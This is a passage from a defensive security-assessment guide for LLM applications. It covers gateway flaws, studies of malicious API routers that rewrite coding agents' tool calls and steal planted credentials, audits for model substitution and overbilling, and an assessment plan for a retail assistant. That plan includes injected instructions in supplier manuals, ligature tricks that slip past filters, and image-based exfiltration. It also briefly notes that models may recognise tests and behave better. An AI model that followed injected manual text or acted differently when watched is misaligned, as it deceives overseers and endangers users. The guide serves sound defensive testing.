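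Infosecurity Magazine relayed advice to install LiteLLM 1.83.9 or later, but by October many of those later versions had a similar vulnerability. In CVE-2026-84377, the list of forbidden parameters was still incomplete, and LiteLLM did not check parameters nested inside other fields. Crosley notes that every final release before 9 August was affected. A list of permitted parameters is safer, because a list of forbidden ones goes out of date whenever a developer adds a parameter.

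On 21 October, attackers compromised the release process again. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.107.0 contained malware that stole credentials and reached both PyPI and the Docker registry. Anyone who installed each update immediately was at risk. To reduce this risk, an operator can pin an approved version by its hash and wait a few days before routine updates, but still patch exploited flaws at once.

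An assessor should call every administrative function with the least privileged key, and check that the gateway rejects the default key. Nearly one in ten public LiteLLM servers still accepted the default key in September, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). In a test environment with a dummy provider key, the assessor can also try to redirect a request to their own server by putting its address at the top level of the request, then nesting it inside each of the other fields in turn. The gateway fails this test if the dummy key reaches the assessor's server.

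### What 428 gateways did

An attacker who takes over an honestly run gateway gains the same powers as a dishonest operator. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) measured how often operators abuse these powers. They bought access to 28 gateways through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

According to Crosley's summary of the full paper, the researchers opened an account at each gateway and connected a sandboxed coding agent. They gave the agent a random selection of tasks that required shell commands, package installation and file changes. The sandbox executed every tool call the gateway returned and recorded network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate analysis agent then reviewed anything suspicious. The traffic also contained canary credentials, including keys for AWS and an Ethereum wallet,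 so that any later use would reveal a theft.

| Behaviour | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call into a malicious one | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only after a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

These counts are minimums, because an operator who copied a credential and never used it would not appear in them. The sample is also narrow, since most of the gateways came from Chinese-language markets and communities, and two open-source templates dominated the free ones. The study did not test OpenRouter or companies' own LiteLLM servers, so its rates don't apply to them. It also doesn't show whether paid gateways are safer, because one case in 28 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%.

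An honest reseller can still pass traffic to a bad one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured gateways as decoys, and other operators began routing their customers through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking the user, so a command altered by the gateway would have run immediately.

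### Tool calls that the client had forbidden

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 gateways that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official APIs, and the rest charged the same or more. They ran one round of tests in early October and another 11 to 18 days later, and compared the results with official responses.

They found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to harmless requests about code and software installation. This offers limited reassurance because the answers came from only 20 operators. If malicious operators were as common here as in the larger study (9 in 428), a sample of 20 would still have about a 65% chance of including none. The requests also contained no credentials and the client executed no tools, so an attack triggered by either would not have appeared.

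The tests did reveal a problem with permissions. A client can set tool_choice to "none" to forbid tool calls. In the first round, four gateways returned 30 tool calls despite this setting, 24 of them from a single gateway. The official APIs returned none, and the gateways returned none in the second round. The calls named a harmless test tool, which suggests that an attack is less likely than an error in passing on the setting or translating the response, but Wu and colleagues could not establish the cause. The client should itself reject any tool call it did not permit.

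### Detecting a substituted model

An operator can save money by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. To detect this, Wu and colleagues selected 25 questions for each advertised model that it usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times through the gateway and through the official API, then tested whether the difference in accuracy was larger than chance would explain.

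They also simulated gateways that replace only some answers. The table gives the percentage of simulations that the test flagged for each share of replaced answers.

| Advertised model | Actual substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1 | 54.2 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
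| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0.0 | 4.0 | 77.7 | 100.0 |

An operator who replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with Luna's would almost always pass the audit. Real audits may perform worse than these figures suggest, because Wu and colleagues used the same substitute responses to choose the questions and to run the simulations.

In the first round, the test flagged seven of the ten cheaper gateways and two of the other ten (p = 0.07). The largest gap was at a gateway whose "Opus 5" answered 40.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API. Of the 35 pairs of gateway and model that the researchers tested twice, the test flagged nine both times, five only the first time and two only the second. The gateway in one of those last two pairs sometimes returned the answer that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature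 had not yet been awarded, and sometimes returned a correct answer to the same question. This would fit a gateway that sends part of its traffic to an older model.

Added instructions can also lower accuracy, so a flag does not prove substitution. In an early pilot, the official Opus answered 6 of 40 questions correctly when told to admit ignorance, and 20 of 40 after the researchers removed that instruction. A customer who finds a gap should therefore ask the operator about hidden instructions and fallback models before accusing it of fraud.

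For an open-weight model, an auditor can run a trusted copy and compare outputs more directly. Even then, an operator who recognises the audit can send the audit requests to the real model. Wu and colleagues also cite work on training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's characteristic answers.

### Checking the bill

A gateway controls both the token count it reports and the account balance it displays, so agreement between them shows only that the operator calculated the charge correctly from its own count. Wu and colleagues could read balances at six gateways, and all six charged exactly what their reported counts and listed prices implied. But one of them, which the paper calls R11, reported far more input tokens than the official API did for the same question to Astra.

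R11 charged $1.50 per million uncached input tokens and $0.15 per million cached ones. At those prices, the question works out as follows.

| | Official count | R11's count |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached input tokens | 36 | 194 |
| Cached input tokens | 0 | 4,224 |
| Total | 36 | 4,418 |
| Input charge at R11's prices | $0.000054 | $0.000925 |

R11 counted about 123 times as many tokens but charged only about 17 times as much for the input, because it billed most of the extra tokens at the cheaper cached rate. The extra charge is tiny for one question but comes to about $870 for a million questions. If the addition stays the same size for longer prompts, it would raise the input charge for a 20,000-token contract by only about 3%.

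The extra tokens may be real. A gateway that adds several thousand tokens of its own instructions to each prompt would produce a fixed, mostly cached surplus like this one, and the provider would charge the gateway for those tokens. The gateway's operator could also report a false number. The client can't tell which is true from the count alone, but it pays for tokens it did not send in either case.

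An auditor can separate a fixed addition from a count that grows too fast by sending a short and a long prompt. If N is the reference count and R the gateway's, then

R = a + bN,

where a is the fixed addition and b should be 1. Suppose the reference counts are 36 and 1,036. If the gateway reports 4,418 and 5,418, it adds 4,382 tokens to each prompt and counts the rest correctly. If it reports 4,418 and 5,918, b is 1.5, so it charges for three tokens for every two in the customer's text.

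For an open-weight model, the auditor can fill in the chat template and count N locally. Counting only the message text would omit the template's markers and make an accurate gateway appear to overcount slightly. For a closed model, the official API's count is usually the best reference. Output tokens are harder to check because the client may be charged for reasoning that it never sees.

### What probing cannot rule out

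If a gateway tampers with a random 1% of requests, an auditor who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99^300). This calculation doesn't apply if the tampering depends on a trigger. One gateway in Liu and colleagues' study behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Another tampered only when the agent ran without user approval on a Rust or Go project, so no number of requests about a Python project would have exposed it.

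A gateway can pass any finite set of tests and still treat an untested request differently, perhaps because of a date, a keyword or the customer's account. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the gateways they studied may have had triggers that their tests never activated.

Auditors can still make it harder for a gateway or router to hide misbehavior behind a trigger that activates it only under certain conditions. They should send probes from the production account, with the same agent and settings as real work, and keep sending them at unpredictable intervals. A trigger aimed at the company's real traffic is then more likely to respond to the probes too. But a clean result covers only the conditions tested, and no probe can reveal an operator who silently copies prompts.

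### Four remedies

The remedies differ in what they prove, so an operator may need more than one.

| Remedy | What it establishes | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the provider | No gateway read or changed the traffic | The provider's own honesty and security |
| Provider-signed responses | The signed fields are as the provider sent them | That nobody copied the prompt, or changed it before it reached the provider |
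| Attested gateway | A known program relayed the traffic unchanged | That the program has no flaws, and that the provider is honest |
| Limits on what the client executes | Every action is on a permitted list | That the model requested the action |

Connecting directly to each provider is the simplest remedy, but the customer loses the single key and automatic switching between providers, and some regions have no direct access. Running LiteLLM on the customer's own server removes the outside operator but leaves the customer responsible for every flaw described above.

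Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses, much as email servers sign messages to prove which domain sent them. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool call and its arguments, the reason generation stopped, and a random number from the client that prevents reuse of an old response. The client would check the signature before running anything. Crosley reports that no major provider offered this when Liu and colleagues wrote. The signature would not cover the prompt, so a dishonest gateway could change the prompt, pass on the client's random number and return a correctly signed answer to the wrong question. Adding a hash of the request to the signed fields would prevent this. Signing a token count would show who reported it, but not that it is correct.

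Xie and colleagues' design, AEGIS, needs no help from the provider. The part of the gateway that handles plaintext runs in an enclave, an area of memory that the processor isolates even from the machine's administrator. The processor's security hardware signs a statement containing a hash of the enclave's program and the key for its encrypted connection. A small program on the client's side sends the prompt only if this hash matches that of the published, audited code. The enclave then forwards the prompt unchanged, and only to provider addresses fixed in its program. The operator's ordinary software still checks customers' keys, chooses a provider account and handles billing, but it never receives the text.

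In the designers' own tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had defined, and added about six milliseconds per request. The code that customers must trust is 851 lines long, which is short enough to audit, though an audit can miss violations. When Xie and colleagues planted ten violations in the code, one coding agent found all ten and another found eight.

The design does not protect against physical attacks on the processor or hide the length and timing of messages. The operator still chooses the provider account, so customers could still share a prefix cache through pooled credentials. An operator that can't read the text also can't filter it or convert it between providers' formats, so those functions have to move to the client or into the enclave, where they add to the code that needs auditing.

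A client that runs tools needs its own limits, which can be used with any gateway. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) placed a tampering gateway in front of four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Without added protection, none of the agents stopped any of the four types of tampering. Lists of permitted commands and review by a second model reduced the harm but did not prevent it.

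Crosley reports similar results from Liu and colleagues. In a synthetic test, a rule that limited downloads to approved sites and installations to approved packages blocked every malicious sample, with 1.0% false positives. An attacker who knew about the rule got past it every time. Screening for unusual tool calls caught 89.0% of plain attacks and about half of the disguised ones, with 6.7% false positives.

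The order system's own permission check is harder to bypass because the gateway can't change it. But a tampered tool call could still cancel a different order belonging to the same employee. To prevent that, the order system can prompt the employee to confirm the exact order number over a connection that does not pass through the gateway.

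## How should an assessor plan, run and score the tests?

Each component needs its own tests, but an assessor rarely has the time, money or permission to run them all. The assessor has to choose the tests and define what counts as a failure before seeing any results. The procedure below broadly follows OWASP's recommended order, but adds permission and limits at the start and a separate confirmation step before scoring.

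| Step | What the assessor writes down |
|---|---|
| 1. Authorisation | Permission from every company whose systems the tests will touch |
| 2. Limits | Permitted data, a spending cap and conditions for stopping |
| 3. Component map | Each component's owner, version, input, output and log |
| 4. Trust boundaries | What each attacker can write, and where trust in it should end |
| 5. Test selection | Hypotheses, each with a test oracle and a number of runs |
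| 6. Execution | The input, output and settings of every run |
| 7. Confirmation | Results from fresh cases and controls |
| 8. Scoring | A severity, with reasons |
| 9. Reporting | Findings, clean results and untested areas |
| 10. Retesting | Changes that would make a result out of date |

Suppose the retailer is about to launch a support assistant for shoppers. A shopper types a question on a web page, and a search program retrieves passages from supplier-uploaded product manuals and the shopper's order record. The first filter checks the question and the passages. A prompt builder combines them and sends them through the retailer's gateway to a hosting company, which runs an open-weight model. The second filter checks the answer, and the web page converts it from Markdown to HTML.

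### Permission, data and money

The retailer can authorise tests of its own web page, search program, prompt builder and gateway, but not of the hosting company's servers or a filter that another vendor runs. An API key allows ordinary requests to those services, but their terms may forbid load tests, security probes or certain kinds of text. The assessor needs written permission for anything the terms forbid or leave unclear. The permission should list the testers, accounts, dates and methods, and name someone at each company who can stop the tests.

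The assessor should run the tests from a separate account, not the one that serves shoppers, because the provider may suspend an account that sets off its abuse detection. The test data should be invented shoppers and orders, because prompts can remain in the logs of the gateway, the host and the filter vendor. If a real customer's data appears anyway, the assessor should stop that test, keep only enough evidence to prove the leak, and report it at once.

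The cost is easy to estimate from token counts. Twelve tests of the model, with 300 runs in each of two conditions, make 7,200 requests, or 21.6 million input tokens at 3,000 per request. Long conversations use more tokens because the application usually sends the whole history on every turn. If a prompt starts at 2,500 tokens and grows by 500 per turn, a 20-turn conversation uses 145,000 input tokens, and 300 such conversations use 43.5 million. The budget still has to include some long conversations, since OWASP warns that resistance to single requests doesn't predict how a system behaves over a long session. The assessor should set a spending cap on the provider account as well as in the test script, in case the script fails to stop.

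### Components and attackers

The component map should be precise enough for someone else to repeat the tests. For the support assistant, the map includes the gateway's version, the filters' policy names, the hashes of the tokenizer and chat template, and the model identifier that the host reports. The retailer has to ask the host which version of the inference engine it runs. If the host won't disclose the version, the report should list it as unknown.

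The assessor then draws a trust boundary for each attacker, the point after which the system must not rely on what that attacker supplied.

| Attacker | What they control | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper | Questions and their timing | The web page: a login identifies the shopper, but nothing in a question can grant access to someone else's order |
| Supplier | The text of a manual | The upload page: every later program must treat the manual as data |
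| Another customer of the host | Their own requests | The host's engine: their requests must not affect or reveal the retailer's |
| Intruder in the gateway | All traffic and the host's key | The web page: it must treat every answer as untrusted |

One person can cross two boundaries. A supplier can also open a shopper's account and see how the assistant answers questions about the manual.

### Choosing the tests

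The next table gives one hypothesis for each main component. The severities are provisional and assume that the test confirms the hypothesis.

| Component | Hypothesis | Harmless test | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A shopper's credentials work on administrator functions | Use them to request the settings page, without changing anything | The gateway's response and access log | Critical |
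| Search program | One shopper can retrieve another's order | Search as test shopper A for a canary in test shopper B's order | The passages returned | High |
| First filter | It checks manuals before normalisation | Upload a blocked, made-up word in two spellings | The text at the filter and the tokenizer | Medium |
| Tokenizer | Markers in a manual become reserved ids | Upload a manual that quotes the model's markers | Token ids from the production code | High |
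| Model | It follows instructions in a manual | Upload an instruction to print a random product code | The share of answers with the code | Low alone |
| Second filter | Shoppers see streamed text before the filter has checked it | Stream a fixed answer with a blocked word at the end | The text that reached the browser | Medium |
| Web page | It loads images from answers | Return a fixed answer with an image address on the assessor's server | The server's log | Medium alone |
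| Host | Customers share a prefix cache | Send the same random text from two test accounts | Cached-token counts and delays | Medium |

Before attacking a control, the assessor should confirm that it works on ordinary input. A filter that blocks nothing, for example, may be disconnected. As OWASP points out, without this check the assessor cannot tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

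The assessor should submit test manuals through the suppliers' upload page, not in a handwritten prompt. OWASP advises testers to check that the search program returns the planted text before testing whether the model acts on it. If the text never reaches the model, a clean answer is not evidence that the model resists it. Some of the planted text should be in manuals that rank low in the search results, since a later ranking step can move them up. After the tests, the assessor deletes the manuals to clean up the system, then searches for them again to check that deletion worked, because an index or cache may keep a copy.

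### Changing one thing at a time

In most of these tests, the assessor prepares two inputs that have the same meaning but differ in one detail of how they are written or processed, then compares the results at each stage. Apart from random variation, any difference in the results must come from that detail. This method produced some of the clearest results in earlier studies. Zhan and colleagues compared different token sequences that decode to the same bytes, and Fahey sent the same kind of prompt by three routes.

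The assessor can vary the representation, for example by changing the spelling of a word or moving a sentence from the question to a manual. They can also vary the component, for example by switching off a filter, bypassing the gateway or using another tokenizer. The same method works on tools. *The first real standard for AI security* (2026) describes how the security company PromptArmor got an agent from the data company Snowflake to run a command without the required approval, because the approval check didn't inspect the whole command. An assessor could have found the gap by giving the same commands to the check and the shell and comparing what each recognised.

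An assessor must test the model, the classifier and the program that cleans the input on the same samples, and each should use its own production tokenizer. NHIMG, an industry site, also recommends using the same samples and matching production, but it recommends the same tokenizer for all three. If the filter and the model have different tokenizers in production, a shared one would hide the disagreement the assessor is looking for.

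Some faults appear only when two conditions occur together. SearchLeak, for example, required an image in an answer that was still streaming. If an assistant has six settings with two options each, testing every combination takes 2^6 = 64 cases, but six well-chosen cases can cover every pairing of options from any two settings. If one of the six fails, the assessor changes one setting at a time until the failure disappears.

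### Locating a fault

To test the first filter, the assessor adds the made-up word "zorfin" to the filter's list of blocked terms. Manual A spells the word with six ordinary letters, while Manual B replaces the "f" and "i" with the single "fi" ligature character. In the test environment, the filter records its verdicts without blocking anything, so both manuals pass through the whole pipeline.

With full logs, the assessor can compare the two manuals stage by stage.

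| Stage | Manual A | Manual B |
|---|---|---|
| Word in the search result | 6 code points, 6 bytes | 5 code points, 7 bytes |
| Word at the first filter | 6 code points, 6 bytes | 5 code points, 7 bytes |
| First filter's verdict | Block | Allow |
| Word after the prompt builder | 6 code points, 6 bytes | 6 code points, 6 bytes |
| Token ids of the word | Same as B | Same as A |

The spellings still differ at the filter but match after the prompt builder, so the prompt builder must have normalised the text after the filter checked it. Each program works correctly by itself, but they run in the wrong order.

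With partial logs, the assessor may have only the filter's verdicts and the host's token counts. The filter blocked Manual A, so it receives manuals, and a lack of coverage can't explain why Manual B passed. Either a later program rewrote the word, or the model received the ligature and understood it anyway. Because the model is open-weight, the assessor can run its tokenizer locally on both spellings, with the word repeated 50 times to make any difference obvious. If the local counts differ but the host reports equal counts, a program rewrote the word before tokenization. The assessor can then bypass the prompt builder in the test environment to check whether it rewrote the word.

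An assessor who has access only to the public chat page needs the retailer to add the blocked term and upload the manuals. In this setup, the filter blocks as it would in production. A question about Manual A gets a refusal, and a question about Manual B gets an answer containing the term. The model has no reason to refuse a made-up word, so the refusal probably came from a filter. The assessor can report as confirmed that blocking depends on the spelling, but can report the order in which the filter and the normalisation run only as a probable explanation.

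Good logs save much of this work. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends recording the input, preprocessing steps, model version, output and any filtering. It also notes that when the same input can produce different outputs, a signed record of the output alone proves little, so the record should link the output to its input and settings.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Token ids and permission checks normally give the same result every time, but a model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, when the engine always picks the most likely token, because batching causes rounding differences. The assessor should therefore write the test oracle, the rule that decides whether an answer passes, before the first run, to avoid the temptation to adjust it to fit the answers. In one of OWASP's examples, the tester asks for a person's phone number and searches the answer for any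 series of digits. In the support assistant, that rule would fail a refusal that mentions order 48213. Planting an invented phone number and searching for exactly that number is more reliable. The oracle also has to specify how to score timeouts, errors and blocked requests, because leaving them out afterwards can change the failure rate.

### What 300 clean runs prove

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

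p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, this gives 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, 1%. A single failure raises the bound considerably.

| Independent trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

The formula requires independent trials, but runs of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the assessor runs 30 prompts ten times each, for 300 runs. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt is ρ and each prompt has m runs, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 300 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, that is about 55 trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. The assessor can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, so the cautious choice is to count each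 of the 30 prompts as one trial and report a bound of 9.5%.

Even 300 independent trials are weak evidence of how a system will withstand an attacker who adapts. The bound applies only to the kind of input the assessor sampled, and an attacker will search for the input that works best. Suppose one wording in 1,000 always succeeds and the others never do. A random sample of 300 wordings would have a 74% chance of including none that work, but an attacker who found one could use it on every request. The assessor should therefore set a separate budget for adaptive testing, where the tester studies each response and changes the next attempt. The report should give the number of attempts and hours this took, without turning them into a failure rate.

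A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in production. This can distort tests of whether the model follows an instruction, so a plausible product code is a better canary in those tests than the words "security test". Recognising a test can't change how a tokenizer encodes a marker or whether a gateway checks a user's role, so *The first real standard for AI security* goes too far when it argues that the problem makes every verification result suspect.

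### Comparing two conditions

Matched pairs make small differences easier to detect. Suppose the assessor uploads 200 manuals with a canary instruction behind real markers, and the same 200 with the markers misspelled. The model follows the instruction in 40 cases with real markers and 30 with misspelled ones. If the assessor treats these as two separate groups, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

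Comparing the results pair by pair gives more information. The model followed both versions in 28 pairs, only the version with real markers in 12, and only the version with misspelled markers in two. If the spelling made no difference, the model would be equally likely to follow either version in each of the 14 pairs where it followed only one. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then occur about 1.3% of the time.

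But an assessment includes many comparisons. With 40 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. The result above doesn't meet that threshold, so the assessor should repeat the comparison on fresh manuals before calling the result a finding. If only five comparisons look promising enough to repeat, the threshold for the second round is 0.05 / 5 = 0.01.

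To confirm a finding, the assessor should also run a control without the suspected cause and have a second person follow the written steps. For corrupted answers, GRIEF's check of the log-probabilities helps rule out a near-tie.

### Scoring by impact and reach

The attack success rate is a poor measure of severity. Suppose shoppers can make the assistant write a rude poem in 60% of attempts, and can make it reveal another shopper's address in 0.5%. Only the person who asked sees the poem. An attacker who tries for the address 500 times has a 92% chance of getting it at least once, if the attempts are independent. At one request per minute, 500 attempts take just over eight hours.

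An attack with a low success rate can also harm many people if the attacker puts it in a document that many conversations use. For example, a supplier could upload a manual with a hidden instruction. If the manual appears in 20,000 conversations per month and the instruction works in 0.5% of them, that single upload affects about 100 conversations per month.

OWASP recommends judging an agent's failures by how much the agent can do without approval and whether the effect persists across sessions, can spread to other agents, and can be reversed. For retrieved documents, the main considerations are whether the failure crosses a permission boundary, how many documents it affects, and what actions could follow. OWASP also warns against dismissing a serious outcome just because it was rare in testing.

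*The first real standard for AI security* describes how, in February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that the title of a public GitHub issue could lead to the theft of credentials for publishing Cline, a coding tool with millions of users. A single successful attack could have exposed all of those users, so the success rate per attempt hardly matters.

The success rate is still useful for estimating how many people a failure would affect and how long an attack would take. The OWASP AI Exchange calculates that an attack that needs 10,000 requests takes about seven days at one request per minute. That may give a security team time to respond to an alert, but they have no such time if an attacker can exploit a permission failure on the first request.

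When one finding makes another worse, the assessor should also score them together. Suppose the model follows instructions in a manual. This is a low-severity problem if the model can only print a product code. Image loading is a medium-severity problem if nobody can influence the answer. Together they could send a shopper's order details to a supplier's server, so their combined severity is high.

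### One finding, written up

The filter test produces the following entry in the report.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | The first filter checks supplier manuals before normalisation |
| Severity | Medium |
| Attacker | Any supplier with an upload account |
| Versions | Prompt builder 2.3, filter policy 7, and the tokenizer with the hash in the component map |
| Test | Two manuals contained the blocked word "zorfin", one in ordinary letters and one with a ligature |
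| Result | With blocking on, the filter stopped the first manual and allowed the second, both times. The second reached the model in ordinary letters, and 41 of 50 answers repeated the word (95% interval: 69% to 90%) |
| Impact | The same filter keeps outside phone numbers out of manuals, so a supplier could probably direct shoppers to a false helpline. The assessor did not test phone numbers |
| Reach | Every shopper whose question retrieves the manual, up to 20,000 conversations per month |
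| Cause | The prompt builder applies NFKC after the filter has run |
| Repair | Normalise manuals before filtering, and don't rewrite them afterwards |
| Retest | Repeat both manuals, then check that ordinary manuals still pass and keep their meaning |
| Not tested | Scanned manuals and manuals in languages other than English |

The severity is medium because the finding doesn't expose anyone's data, and the retailer knows who uploaded each manual and can withdraw it. If the test with phone numbers succeeded, the severity should rise to high, since shoppers could lose money before anyone noticed.

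The fix is to normalise untrusted input before validating it, an old rule of secure programming that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) gives to Java programmers. Since NFKC can change the meaning of text, the retailer may prefer to give the model an NFC copy and have the filter check both the NFC and NFKC forms.

The report should also list the tests that found no problems, with the bounds on their results, and everything the assessor did not test. OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings. In this assessment, the gaps would include the host's internal ports, which the assessor had no permission to scan.

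### When to test again

A result applies only to the versions in the component map. The assessor should repeat the marker tests after a change of tokenizer or chat template, the coverage and false-alarm tests after a change of filter policy, and every test that depends on the model's answers after a change of model. Retests are also needed when a document source or language is added, the gateway or host changes, or a flaw in any component is published. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends logging model deployments, rollbacks, prompt updates and changes to safeguards, and the same log can show when retests are due.

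The host may make changes without notice, so the regular check with fixed prompts should cover refusals as well as token counts. OWASP advises running the full attack tests regularly, and at least before each deployment.

### Three OWASP references

OWASP publishes three references that an assessor might follow. The *AI Testing Guide*, first published in November 2025, is a catalogue of tests. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists 191 requirements in 12 chapters, at three levels of assurance. The AI Exchange, which includes the testing advice above, explains threats, controls and test procedures.

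The *AI Testing Guide* has 32 tests: 14 for applications, seven for models, six for infrastructure and five for data. Much of the AISVS column below comes from OWASP's *AI Security Controls Inventory*, an appendix to an AISVS draft that preceded version 1.0.

| Subject | AI Testing Guide | AISVS | AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizers | No test title names them | Limits on token counts, but no listed check for forged control tokens | Not mentioned in the testing chapter |
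| Normalisation | No test title names it | NFC, mapping of look-alike letters and removal of invisible characters | Tests with varied encoding and formatting, and logs of preprocessing |
| Filters | Broader tests for prompt injection and unsafe output | Input screening, output classifiers and logs of filter actions | Attacks through the production API, and checks for false alarms |
| Gateways | No test title names them; supply-chain tampering is the closest | No listed control for model gateways | Tests of access control at API gateways, and a one-line scenario for substituted models |

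A checklist based on the draft could pass the support assistant despite the finding above. *The first real standard for AI security* describes the draft's rule as requiring Unicode normalisation before tokenization. The prompt builder meets this rule because it normalises the text before tokenization, even though the filter has already run. The draft inventory also specifies NFC, which leaves the "fi" ligature unchanged. A better rule would require the filter and the model to receive the same normalised text. Another control in the inventory, removing every invisible character, would damage legitimate text.

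AISVS deliberately covers only risks specific to AI systems, not general application security, according to OWASP's *Preface* to a draft of the standard. Many of the gateway and parser flaws in LiteLLM, vLLM and SGLang were ordinary programming mistakes, so an assessor also needs a conventional standard such as OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard.

*The first real standard for AI security* made two further criticisms of the draft in April 2026. It objected that the draft required a prompt injection detector but didn't suggest how to choose an acceptable detection rate or false-positive rate. It also estimated that teams using a model through an API control "maybe 10%" of what the standard covers, and called for separate lists of customer and provider duties. AISVS now has a research wiki with audit steps and evidence for each requirement, which partly addresses the first criticism,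 but an audit step doesn't determine how many errors an application can tolerate. The second criticism is a good reason to list an owner for every component in the map.

In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard recommends using the AISVS for penetration tests, design reviews and purchasing. The suggestion is reasonable, though Beard works for LRQA, which sells penetration tests. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems, and the retailer could ask its host for evidence that it meets specific requirements.

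References to AISVS should include the version number, as in v1.0-C9.4.3. Requirement 9.4.3 concerned tamper-evident audit logs in the draft inventory, but in version 1.0 it concerns regularly replacing agents' credentials. If a report cites only "9.4.3", a developer could fix the wrong thing.

For the support assistant, the AI Exchange is the most useful guide to procedure, and AISVS helps with wording requirements. The assessor can organise the report by the test titles OWASP lists in the *AI Testing Guide*, but has to add specific tests for tokenizers and model gateways. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a new Top 10 for LLM Applications in September, but AISVS describes the Top 10 as a way to raise awareness, so the list works better as a set of labels than as a test plan.

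### What automated scanners cover

A scanner sends many attack prompts to a model or application and judges the answers by matching patterns or using another model. The AI Exchange reviewed five open-source tools for generative AI: PyRIT from Microsoft, Garak from NVIDIA, Prompt Fuzzer, Guardrail and Promptfoo. It compared them against 15 threats and credited each with covering two. One was inputs that mislead a model, which all five covered. The second was direct prompt injection for four of the tools and indirect prompt injection for Promptfoo. The review credited none of them with detecting data disclosure, denial of service or output that contains an injection.

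The review describes the tools as of September 2024, so it is a poor guide to their current features. An assessor should check each tool's latest list of tests and run the tool against a deliberately vulnerable copy of the assistant. If the tool misses a fault planted in the copy, a clean result on the real system is weak evidence that the real system is free of that fault.

Testing only through the system's answers has limits that newer attack prompts can't remove. A scanner with access only to the chat page can't read token ids, compare a filter's input with the model's, or identify which component refused a request. It also can't determine that order 48213 belongs to someone else unless the assessor supplies that fact. A scanner with access to logs and test accounts could check these things, but only if someone writes the tests for that particular system.

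Scanners can send thousands of known attacks with varied wording after every update, which no human tester would do by hand. The assessor can turn each confirmed finding into an automatic test with its own canary and oracle, so that the test with the "zorfin" manuals runs again whenever the retailer changes its prompt builder or filter.
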